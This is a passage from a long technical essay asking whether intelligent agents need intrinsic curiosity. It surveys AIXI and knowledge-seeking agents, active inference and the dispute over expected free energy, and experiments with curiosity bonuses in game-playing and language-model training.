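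### What the ideal agents leave open

A mind can have knowledge as its only final goal, and KL-KSA is a precise example. AIXI is defined just as precisely but does not have that goal, and Aslanides and colleagues note that their implementations of the two differ only in the utility function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, including knowledge seeking. In this theory the same methods of learning and planning serve whatever goal the designer supplies, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect.

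Some theorists resist this conclusion. The 2014 journal version of Orseau's paper, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, suggests that AIXI is arguably an incomplete definition of general intelligence because a teacher must supply its rewards. But a designer can remove the teacher by building in any fixed utility function, whether or not it concerns knowledge.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, study Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions. They interpret one term in its formula as an intrinsic drive for empowerment, which means control over its future, and prove that under suitable conditions Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's. This shows that a universal agent can have such a drive and still perform well in the long run, but not that it must have one, because AIXI reaches the same performance without that term.

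Limited foresight and computing power might justify giving real agents curiosity, but AIXI and KL-KSA have neither limit. We therefore can't infer from AIXI's success whether a learner of realistic size would learn well without an intrinsic reward. Both agents are also modelled as separate from their environments, a limitation that *Embedded Agency* (2019) examines, so they don't answer Arbital's question of whether self-reflection might change an agent's goal.

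A real machine may also lack some of the ideal knowledge seeker's strengths. Once KL-KSA knew how the encryption box worked, it would gain at most 128 bits from each new key, because it could work out everything else. A machine that couldn't break the cipher might mistake the million encrypted zeros for a million bits of new information.

The maze experiments suggest how far implemented agents are from the ideal. There are about 70 billion possible 6 × 6 mazes with two kinds of tile, too many for Aslanides and colleagues to list in the computer's memory. Thompson sampling usually did worse in their mazes than the approximation of AIXI, even though Thompson sampling has been proved asymptotically optimal and the approximation has not. It would pick a tile where the dispenser might be, go there and wait, but it couldn't plan a route to a tile more than six steps away.

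## Epistemic value in active inference

KL-KSA is designed to maximize the information it gains, while AIXI gathers information only as a means to reward. Active inference, a theory of brains and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed since the late 2000s, combines the two motives. An active inference agent scores each plan by how well the outcomes it expects match its preferences, and adds credit for what it expects to learn. Friston's supporters see this credit as a consequence of the free energy principle. They apply that principle to every living thing, so if they are right, all living things have a reason to be curious.

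### Persistence and surprise

The principle starts from the fact that living things persist. A fish could be at any temperature, in or out of the water, whole or in pieces, but a living fish stays within a tiny fraction of these states. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, describe this as keeping entropy low. The surprise of an observation o, whether or not the agent feels surprised, is −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability of o under the agent's model. An observation with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10. Entropy is average surprise, so a creature that stays within its usual states, as a fish does by staying in water, keeps its average surprise low.

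An agent usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to add up every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. It can calculate variational free energy instead:

F = Σ Q(s) log [ Q(s) / P(o, s) ]

Here s is a hidden state of the world, Q(s) is the probability the agent currently assigns to that state, and P(o, s) is the joint probability of the observation and the state under the agent's model. F equals the surprise plus the divergence of the agent's beliefs from the correct Bayesian posterior, so it is never smaller than the surprise.

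Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a sign that is correct 80% of the time points left. The surprise is 1 bit. If the agent ignores the sign, its free energy is 1.32 bits. If it raises its belief in "left" to 0.8, free energy falls to 1 bit, the minimum it can reach by changing its beliefs. To reduce free energy further, the agent has to act to get observations its model considers more likely, so perception and action both reduce the same quantity.

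### Scoring a plan

An agent that plans has to consider observations it hasn't made yet. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, score plans by their expected free energy, which they split into a part for preferences and a part for information. For one step of a plan π, its usual form is

G(π) = − Σ Q(o | π) log P̃(o) − Σ Q(o | π) · KL[ Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ]

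Both sums run over the possible observations o. Q(o | π) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o if it follows plan π. Q(s | π) is what it expects to believe about the hidden state before the observation, and Q(s | o, π) is what it would believe afterwards. KL is the divergence between these two beliefs. The agent adds up G over the steps of each plan and favours plans with a low total.

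P̃(o) represents the agent's goals, written as if they were predictions. A thirsty animal's P̃ gives a high probability to drinking. The expected value of log P̃(o) is the plan's pragmatic value, and the expected information gain is its epistemic value. Because both come from logarithms of probabilities, the agent can add them in the same units. In a simulation by Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, food scores 3 nats more than a neutral outcome, so the agent "expects" food about 20 times as strongly. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

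### The T-maze

A simulated rat starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with food in either the left or the right arm. A cue in the lower arm shows which arm has the food. The rat can make two moves, and once it enters the left or right arm it can't leave.

For simplicity, the correct arm always contains food here. Food scores 3 bits, an empty arm −3 and anything else 0. With even prior odds, a perfect cue gives 1 bit of information. A cue that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it gives only 0.28. The table adds the two kinds of value for a rat that updates its beliefs after each move. A higher total means a lower expected free energy.

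| Plan | Pragmatic value | Information, first move | Information, second move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go straight to an arm and stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect cue, then the arm it shows | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 80% cue, then the arm it shows | 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 2.8 |

"Cue first" is the best plan with either cue because it leads to more food. All three plans that end in an arm reveal where the food is, so each yields exactly 1 bit of information in total. A rat that cared only about food would also visit the cue first if it could foresee using what it learned there.

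The value of the cue falls as the rat becomes more certain. A perfect cue gives 0.47 bits if the rat is already 90% sure of the answer, 0.08 bits if it is 99% sure, and nothing if it is certain. Going straight to the likelier arm is better once the rat is more than 75% sure, because it can then spend both moves with the food. In the 2016 simulation, the food changed sides at first, then stayed on one side for the rest of the 32 trials. The rat visited the cue first for about 20 trials, then went straight to the food.

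The epistemic term matters more for an agent that scores fixed sequences of moves, as many active inference programs do. If the food is equally likely to be in either arm, "cue, then left" and "cue, then right" are each expected to yield no more food than a blind guess. The agent can't represent the plan "cue, then whichever arm it shows", so without the epistemic term it has no reason to visit the cue.

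Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, tested the effect of removing that credit. In their T-maze, the agent could learn the food's location only from the cue. Across 200 episodes, agents with the epistemic terms always visited the cue and reached the correct arm. Two versions without those terms never visited the cue and succeeded in 48% and 52% of episodes. However, neither of these versions could plan for how its beliefs would change, so the experiment doesn't show that a planner with that ability would also need the epistemic terms.

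### The claim about everything that persists

The universal claim is that any system that persists behaves as if it minimised free energy, and therefore seeks information. The argument for the first half is that a persisting system must keep its surprise low, and free energy is an upper limit on surprise. Parr and Friston argue for the second half by *reductio ad absurdum*. Suppose a creature minimises free energy, and its actions carry out its beliefs about what it will do. If it didn't believe that it would choose plans with low expected free energy, it would choose other plans and so would not minimise free energy, which contradicts the assumption. It must therefore favour plans with low expected free energy, which include plans that resolve uncertainty.

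The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. If creatures want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since everything in it is predictable. In a passage quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this a biological dead end and infers that perception and action must have purposes beyond reducing surprise.

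*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the standard reply, which is that surprise depends on the agent's model. Evolution and experience have given animals models in which they eat, drink and move about. A human locked in a dark room would soon be hungry and thirsty, which is very surprising under a human model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might find the room quite normal.

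This reply explains why people leave dark rooms, but it relies on preferences evolution gave them. A creature whose model predicted darkness and stillness would stay in the room. The adult sea squirt, fixed to its rock, persists without exploring much. The reply therefore doesn't show that persistence requires curiosity.

The epistemic term gives a different reason to leave, because once an agent knows the room, it has nothing more to learn there. Like KL-KSA, an agent with this term avoids the noisy-TV problem if its model is good. Friston and colleagues therefore expect agents to avoid closing their eyes, which would make all observations alike, and to avoid noisy restaurants, where it is hard to tell what an observation means. But this reason to leave holds only if the epistemic term follows from the principle.

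### Does the epistemic term follow?

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) argues that minimizing free energy does not imply minimizing expected free energy. The *reductio ad absurdum* meant to prove that it does requires a definition of future free energy, and the paper contends that its defenders chose the wrong definition.

They set two conditions for extending free energy into the future. It should still measure the divergence between the agent's posterior beliefs and its model, and it should still be an upper limit on surprise, now averaged over the observations the agent expects. They call the quantity that meets both conditions the free energy of the future. Written as averages over the states and observations the agent expects under a plan, it and the expected free energy look almost the same:

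Free energy of the future = E[ log Q(s | o) − log P̃(o, s) ]

Expected free energy = E[ log Q(s | π) − log P̃(o, s) ]

P̃(o, s) is the agent's model with its preferences built in. The free energy of the future and the expected free energy differ only in that the first uses beliefs after the observation, Q(s | o), and the second uses beliefs before it, Q(s | π). The average of log Q(s | o) − log Q(s | π) is the information gain, so the expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and his co-authors conclude that the epistemic term comes from how the expected free energy is defined.

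The expected free energy also fails their second condition. Information gain can't be negative, so subtracting it generally turns an upper limit on expected surprise into a lower limit. Reducing an upper limit eventually forces surprise down, but an agent can reduce a lower limit by learning more, without reducing its surprise.

Millidge and colleagues go further and say that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible, because one way of splitting this quantity into terms includes information gain as a penalty. That seems too strong. By their own equations, if the agent's inferences are accurate, the free energy of the future equals the pragmatic part of the expected free energy. In the T-maze, it gives a first move to the cue the same score as staying at the centre. It neither penalises nor rewards learning as such, and the lack of a reward is enough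 to block the argument from persistence to curiosity.

They don't want to abolish the epistemic term. They propose another starting point, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants:

KL[ Q(o, s | π) ‖ P̃(o, s) ]

This divergence gives the same credit for information, plus some credit for states whose observations are hard to predict. Unlike the expected free energy, it reduces to ordinary free energy once the observation is known. But somebody still has to choose it. They leave open which quantity, if any, the free energy principle requires, and note that the answer may differ for the continuous-time version of the theory.

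### The defenders' derivations

Parr and Friston offer a way to avoid the *reductio*. They treat future observations as hidden states that the agent can already hold beliefs about, and minimise what they call generalised free energy over past and future together. Beliefs about plans then take the same form as before, without a separate assumption that the agent will minimise expected free energy.

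Information gain enters this derivation through the entropy term. The formula averages over states and observations jointly but uses the sum of their separate entropies. This sum exceeds the joint entropy whenever observations carry information about states, and the difference is the expected information gain. An ordinary free energy would use the joint entropy, so this derivation also depends on a choice, although a less visible one.

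Other defenders argue from the physics of systems that settle into a steady pattern. Ran Wei, of the company VERSES, reports in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) that this argument needs a "precise agent" assumption, under which future actions and future observations have matching entropy. He says it is still an open question whether real environments meet this assumption.

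Researchers have also tried to derive the different versions of the formula from one another. Besides splitting expected free energy into pragmatic and epistemic value, they often split it into risk, which is how far predicted outcomes diverge from preferred ones, and ambiguity, which is how uncertain observations remain when the state is known. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion (2024) looked for a single root definition that yields all four common versions. One candidate lacked a justification, and the other had one but yielded only two of the four versions, neither of them pragmatic plus epistemic value.

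More recent work changes the agent's model instead of the quantity it minimises. Nuijten and colleagues add epistemic priors, which make a plan or state more probable in advance if the agent expects to learn from it. They prove that minimising ordinary variational free energy with these priors amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning how their world works.

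This result lets engineers use standard inference software for planning. It shows that planning by expected free energy is compatible with the principle, but not that the principle requires it, because the proof starts from priors chosen to favour information. These priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still forming. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) makes the addition explicit by rewriting the method as ordinary free energy plus entropy corrections. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result and find that proper planning needs another correction. These papers come from people who work on active inference, but their equations support the critics' main point that free energy alone doesn't produce curiosity.

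Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, suggest that the information terms can also be read as the cost of processing information in an agent with limited resources.

### Comparison with Bayes-optimal planning

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents expected free energy as Bayes-optimal in the senses used in both decision theory and experimental design. These aims can conflict, because the experiment that teaches the agent the most may not lead to the outcomes it prefers.

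Wei sets aside where the formula came from and asks how well an agent would do by following it. He compares three planners, all of which update their beliefs as they go:

- A Bayes-optimal planner takes account of what it will learn and how it will use it.
- A naive planner chooses each action as if it would never learn anything more.
- An active inference planner makes the naive planner's mistake but receives a bonus for information.

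The naive planner undervalues information, and epistemic value partly corrects for this. On this account, epistemic value stands in for the value of information, much as the novelty bonus did for the short-sighted agent choosing between two arms.

Wei proves a smaller upper bound on losses for the planner with the bonus than for the naive one. The improvement can be small, because the part of the bound that depends on information grows with the square of the planning horizon, while the bonus removes only an amount proportional to the horizon. With a horizon of about 100 steps and rewards no larger than 1, it removes about 1 per cent of that part. The proof also assumes that every step brings at least 2 nats of information. The whole T-maze contains only 0.69 nats, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Wei calls these assumptions conservative and notes that in many environments the differences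 between the planners soon become very small.

Epistemic value can also favor the wrong action. In the 2016 maze, the correct arm contains food only 98% of the time, so entering an arm gives 0.86 bits of information, slightly less than a perfect cue but far more than the 0.28 bits from a cue that is right 80% of the time. An agent that scores fixed sequences of actions would therefore go straight into an arm, which it cannot leave, and find food about half the time. Following the weaker cue would have raised its chances to nearly 80%.

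A version called sophisticated inference lets the agent anticipate its future beliefs, which corrects this mistake. However, it keeps the bonus, so it counts useful information twice, once for the food it leads to and once for itself. Wei warns that such an agent may be distracted by information, depending on how strong its preferences are. If a designer multiplies every preference by a number λ, the agent in effect maximises

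reward + (1/λ) × information gain

As λ grows, the agent approaches a pure reward maximiser. When λ is small, it behaves more like a pure knowledge seeker.

Two further tests by Nuijten and colleagues show how much the benefit depends on the task. In a maze with unreliable movement, visiting the cue had a drawback, and the agent could settle for a safe reward of 0.33 instead of trying for 1. With their new method, the agent visited the cue in every episode and always won the full reward. With the usual method of scoring fixed sequences, it visited the cue in only 66% of episodes. In a larger grid, the agent had to find a key and open a door while seeing only the squares around it. It succeeded in 89% of episodes both with and without the epistemic priors, and needed slightly fewer steps without them, about 27 instead of 31. The agent came across the information it needed on its way, so an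 added incentive to look for information brought no advantage.

### Can anyone test the principle?

Parr and Friston accept that many constraints shape behaviour, and say that all of them can be written into the agent's model as prior beliefs. That makes the general principle almost impossible to refute. Whether a rat explores a new cage or hides in a corner, researchers can give it a model that predicts what it did. The claim that people maximise utility is equally hard to refute when nobody specifies their utilities. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* stresses that researchers must work out what an agent minimises case by case, so they test particular models rather than the principle.

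Particular models do make risky predictions. The T-maze model predicts when an animal will stop visiting the cue, and how this should change if the food becomes more attractive. An experimenter could fix P̃ by measuring an animal's preferences in choices without uncertainty, then test how much food it will give up for information. If its preference for food is worth 3 bits, it should give up about a third of a meal for one bit it can't use. A Bayes-optimal forager would give up nothing. Some animals do give up rewards for information they can't use, but that supports many theories of curiosity. Support for this one in particular would require the same exchange rate between food and bits to hold across tasks, without a new λ for each.

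### What "as if" implies about final goals

According to Nuijten and colleagues, the free energy principle describes living systems *as if* they planned by minimising expected free energy. Such a description covers only what a system does, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. In the simplified T-maze, a rat that wants food and information and a rat that wants only food both visit the cue first, then go where it points. An observer could describe both as minimising expected free energy, though only the first rat values information for its own sake.

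Supporters sometimes make the stronger claim, which is about final goals. *Regimes of Expectations* (2019) calls the resolution of uncertainty valuable "in and of itself" and completely independent of expected utility. This is true of a machine whose program actually computes G and picks the plan with the lowest score. Such a machine passes both the payment test and the self-editing test. If the lamp in the sealed room is one of the hidden states in its model, it will give up almost 1 bit's worth of preferred outcomes to learn whether the lamp is on. These conclusions don't follow for a system that merely behaves as if it computed G.

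Even in the machine that computes G, the designer decides how much curiosity matters by choosing P̃. P̃ can give high probability to food, justice or a universe full of paperclips without changing the rest of the formula. If the preference for paperclips is strong enough, the machine will investigate the lamp only when doing so means giving up almost no paperclips.

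## Experiments that reward artificial agents for curiosity

An active inference machine is only as curious as its designer makes it. Engineers who build reinforcement learners make the same choice more openly, because they can add curiosity to the reward as a separate term with its own weight:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The agent receives this total after each action. An experimenter can remove the curiosity reward by setting β to zero, or train the agent on curiosity alone by setting the task reward to zero. Training otherwise identical agents at different settings lets the experimenter measure the effect of curiosity.

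Engineers mostly add an intrinsic reward when task rewards are rare. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for leaving a maze and nothing before that. At first it moves more or less at random, and if it never reaches the exit, it never gets a reward to learn from. An intrinsic reward gives it something to learn from before it reaches the exit.

### Ignoring the leaves

The obvious intrinsic reward is the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain what goes wrong if the agent has to predict every pixel. Leaves moving in a breeze are very hard to predict, so the agent could earn rewards for watching a tree indefinitely. They wanted it to predict only things that it can control or that can affect it. Their method has four steps:

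1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each image into a list of 288 numbers called features.
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training improves the guesses and the features together. The leaves don't help with guessing, so the encoder has no reason to represent them.
3. A forward model takes the features before the action, and the action itself, and predicts the features afterwards.
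4. The agent earns a reward proportional to the squared difference between the predicted and the actual features.

Once the forward model can predict what happens when the agent walks down a corridor, the agent gets almost no curiosity reward there and does better by going somewhere else.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze built from the video game *Doom*, where the only task reward was 1 point for finding a vest. From a starting room about 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a learner that used only epsilon-greedy exploration scored 0 per cent, while the same learner with curiosity scored 100 per cent. From a room 350 steps away, the curious agent achieved a perfect score in two thirds of its runs. When the experimenters replaced the curiosity signal with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so adding just any extra reward was not enough. When they covered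 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise, the curious agent still got a perfect score, but a version that predicted pixels did much worse.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent rewarded only for curiosity crossed about 30 per cent of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because an agent that dies early sees only the start of the level, which soon becomes predictable. It got no further because it kept falling into a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump, and nothing in its experience indicated that there was anything on the other side.

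### Fifty-four environments without a score

A year later, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the task reward from 54 environments. These included 48 games for the Atari 2600 console, a standard set of tests in the field, along with *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robots and two 3D mazes. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can get a high score in some games just by trying to stay alive. The agents treated death like any other event, and avoided it only because it returned them to the familiar start of the game.

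The agents never saw the score, but the experimenters recorded it. Curious agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games when they used features from an inverse model, and in 70 per cent when they used features from a network that kept its random initial settings. One agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies became so long that they broke the software running the game.

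Random play is easy to beat, but in a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent scored lower. Its successes elsewhere were partly due to how the games were designed. In *Breakout*, the player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall, and each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange their games to lead players from one new thing to the next, so seeking novelty tends to earn points. Seeking novelty might be less useful in a setting that wasn't designed this way, such as a paperclip factory.

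The study also included a literal test of the noisy-TV problem. In a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 point at the far end, agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents also rewarded for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training.

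### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the field's favourite test of exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. An early success came from counting. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes a bonus of

β / √(N + 0.01)

where N estimates how often the agent has seen something like the current screen. A completely new screen therefore earns 100 times as much as one the agent has seen 100 times.

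In the same year as the 54-environment study, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler way to measure novelty. A neural network with random, fixed settings, called the target, converts each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent visits. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. The agent receives the error as its bonus.

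The method avoids one cause of the noisy-TV problem. Nobody can predict how a coin will land, but the target network always gives the same numbers for a given picture of the landed coin, so the predictor can learn them.

The table gives the final average scores on six games with very rare rewards. The learner without a bonus used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | No bonus | Bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | Random network bonus | Average human |
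|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The random network bonus made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained with the bonus beat the average human after 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of play at normal speed. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

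The low score of 400 was caused by an unintended noisy TV. The experimenters had made the game occasionally repeat the agent's last action, so an agent standing on the boundary between two rooms couldn't predict which room it would be in next. The agent with the ordinary prediction bonus ended up going back and forth across that boundary.

Once the agents with the random network bonus had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped in and out of laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations continue to earn a bonus because they are hard to get into and survive, which makes them rare in the agents' experience.

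The bonus did little to help the agents plan for the long term. Finishing the level requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors that give an immediate reward. The agents did this only rarely and by luck.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

To deal with noise, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for prediction error. Pathak and colleagues knew of this idea but wrote in 2017 that there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

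Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose an inexpensive way to do it. One network predicts the agent's next observation and gets an update at regular intervals. A second network learns how large the first one's errors were before its latest update. The reward is

intrinsic reward = expected log error before the update − log error now

Suppose the agent's average error on views of a new room falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Its reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If its error on static stays at 0.8, it gets no reward for the static, whereas an agent rewarded for error would now get twice as much from the static as from the room. Both terms of the reward concern the newest observation, so the agent also gets no reward for decoding old data, the method that made Yudkowsky's encryption box so rewarding.

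Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero and is otherwise at least proportional to it. The theorem sets no upper limit on the reward, so a large reward doesn't necessarily mean the agent has learned a lot.

Their experiments compare the method with several others, with and without noise. In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, their agent reached 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when one of the actions replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. It covered more of the maze than any other method in both cases, but another method did very slightly better without noise.

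A second test used a simulated car on a hill, with an extra action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Each figure is the share of 100 bins, which together cover the car's possible positions and speeds, that the agent visited.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
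| Random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress was the method least affected by the noise, but four of the six other methods explored more without noise. The bottom row shows a version of Pathak and colleagues' method, which had worked well with white noise in 2017. That noise was unrelated to the agent's actions, whereas here the agent's own actions switched the noise on, so features that help predict those actions can hardly exclude it.

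In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the new method began to score within 20 million steps, while the random network bonus needed at least 40 million. Rewarding learning progress therefore seems to work better in a noisy world, though the advantage comes from agents ignoring useless information rather than exploring more eagerly.

### Learners without a bonus

If general learners needed an intrinsic reward, removing it should lower performance on many kinds of task. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested whether well-known exploration bonuses help beyond the experiments that introduced them. They used the Rainbow learning algorithm throughout and changed only the bonus. Recent bonuses brought no significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* or on seven games known to be hard to explore. On easier games they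 sometimes lowered the score, occasionally below that of plain epsilon-greedy exploration.

Burda and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, so the two results can both be right. Bonuses have also continued to improve. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) introduces one that outperformed both the random-network bonus and Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. Ali Taïga and colleagues' result still undermines the idea that a bonus makes an agent a better learner in general.

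DreamerV3 is a more impressive example of an agent that learns without a curiosity reward. With a single configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and robot control (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, "Mastering diverse control tasks through world models", *Nature*, 2025). It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without human demonstrations or a training curriculum.

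DreamerV3 has three networks. A world model predicts what actions will lead to, a critic estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor learns to choose actions by practising inside the world model. The preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), gives the actor's objective, which amounts to maximising

task return + η × H(π), with η = 0.0003

H(π) is the entropy of the actor's choice of action, a heuristic that keeps the actor from settling on one action too early. It is the only exploration term in the objective, which contains no reward for novelty, prediction error or learning progress. Choosing completely at random among 20 actions would add only about 0.0009, while the algorithm scales large returns down to a range of roughly 0 to 1. An agent with this objective has no reason to give up reward to look at the lamp in the sealed room, though it may sometimes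 do so at random.

At each step, DreamerV3 measures how far its world model's prediction was from what came next, which is the quantity a curiosity bonus would use. It uses this error to improve the world model but does not reward the actor for it. When Hafner and colleagues switched off different parts of the training, they found that performance depended mostly on the world model learning to reconstruct what the agent had seen, which it does regardless of the task. The agent therefore relies on learning about everything it encounters, but it has no drive to seek out new things.

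A defender of curiosity could point out that DreamerV3 needed far more experience than people do. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond in *Minecraft* within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time, while expert players need 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025). Curiosity might explain some of that difference, but so might everything else a person brings to the game, such as knowing what a pickaxe is for. The task also rewards progress through a sequence of 12 items, which gives the agent some guidance. An agent rewarded only for the diamond might well have needed more help.

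Its successor, Dreamer 4, did not have to explore the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that it learned to obtain diamonds purely from data collected beforehand. Somebody else had to explore *Minecraft* to produce that data.

### A bonus for surprising answers

Researchers have begun to add similar bonuses to the training of language models. A common way to train a model to reason is to have it answer maths problems, check the final answers with a program, and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. The model tends to settle on a few familiar ways of solving problems and stop trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, whose title stands for "curiosity-driven exploration", try to prevent this by rewarding answers that were unlikely under the model's own probabilities. For an answer of T tokens, which are words or parts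 of words, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token | the question and the tokens before it)

where π is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. The measure therefore concerns the model's own output and not anything it has found out about the world.

Used on its own, this would reward gibberish, so the bonus has a cap that depends on the ordinary reward r:

total reward = r + ω × min( |r| / κ, α × B )

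Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is the weight, which can change during training. This illustrative example uses α = 1, ω = 1 and κ = 3, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each token has a probability of 0.9 in a "confident" answer and 0.5 in an "unsure" one.

| Answer | B | Bonus after the cap | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
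| Correct, unsure | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, unsure | 0.69 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The model gets the largest reward for correct answers reached by unfamiliar reasoning and the largest penalty for confident mistakes. A wrong answer whose tokens each had a probability of 5 per cent gets a total of −0.67 with the cap. Without the cap it would get 2, more than any correct answer in the table.

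Dai and colleagues tested the bonus on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The model's average score on four sets of maths problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. On two sets from the AIME, a hard American competition, it rose from about 21 to between 23 and 24 per cent, which is less than one extra problem out of 30. Training without the bonus eventually left the model as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and the bonus prevented this. A second version rewards disagreement among several estimates of how well an unfinished answer will turn out. With 16 estimates, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 per cent, but with two it hardly changed.

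These gains were modest, came from one model, and depended on the timing of the bonus. When the bonus had a constant weight throughout training, the average was 48.2 per cent, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at the beginning and then removed it abruptly.

### What a designer's bonus can prove

The best evidence here that a learner needs curiosity comes from the *Doom* maze, where an agent without curiosity scored 0 per cent and an otherwise identical agent with it scored 100. But the first agent explored only by acting at random now and then, which is about the weakest method there is. The result shows that a learner needs some adequate way of finding rewards. To show that it needs an intrinsic reward, the experimenters would have had to rule out better heuristics, planning, and data collected by someone else. The results of DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 suggest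 that this would be difficult.

These agents have real drives while the bonus lasts. The agents that lingered at the television passed the payment test, because they delayed reaching the goal to watch pictures that could never help them reach it. They could not take the self-editing test, because they had no way to change β.

The experimenters could change the curiosity bonus, and Dai and colleagues got their best results by removing it once it was no longer needed. Even if a machine needs a curiosity drive early in training to become highly intelligent, the finished machine might not have one.

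In all these experiments, a person wrote the intrinsic reward and chose its weight. The experiments can therefore measure how much a given drive helps a given learner in a given environment, but they cannot show that a learner would acquire the drive by becoming more intelligent. A fairer test of that claim would let evolution or some other search choose the reward, and check whether curiosity emerges.

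## Experiments in which curiosity is evolved or learned

Evolution selects for offspring, but animals mostly want other things, such as food, sex and novelty. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this difference into a search problem. A designer, or evolution, cares about some measure of fitness. The agent has no access to that measure and learns to maximise an internal reward instead. The search tries many internal rewards and keeps the one whose learners end up fittest:

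r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

Here h is everything that happens in the life of a learner with reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over lives in different environments. Finding r* is called the optimal reward problem. Fitness itself is one candidate for r, so a learner with reward r* can't do worse on average than one rewarded for fitness itself. It may do better, in which case we can check whether r* resembles curiosity.

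### A bird looking for worms

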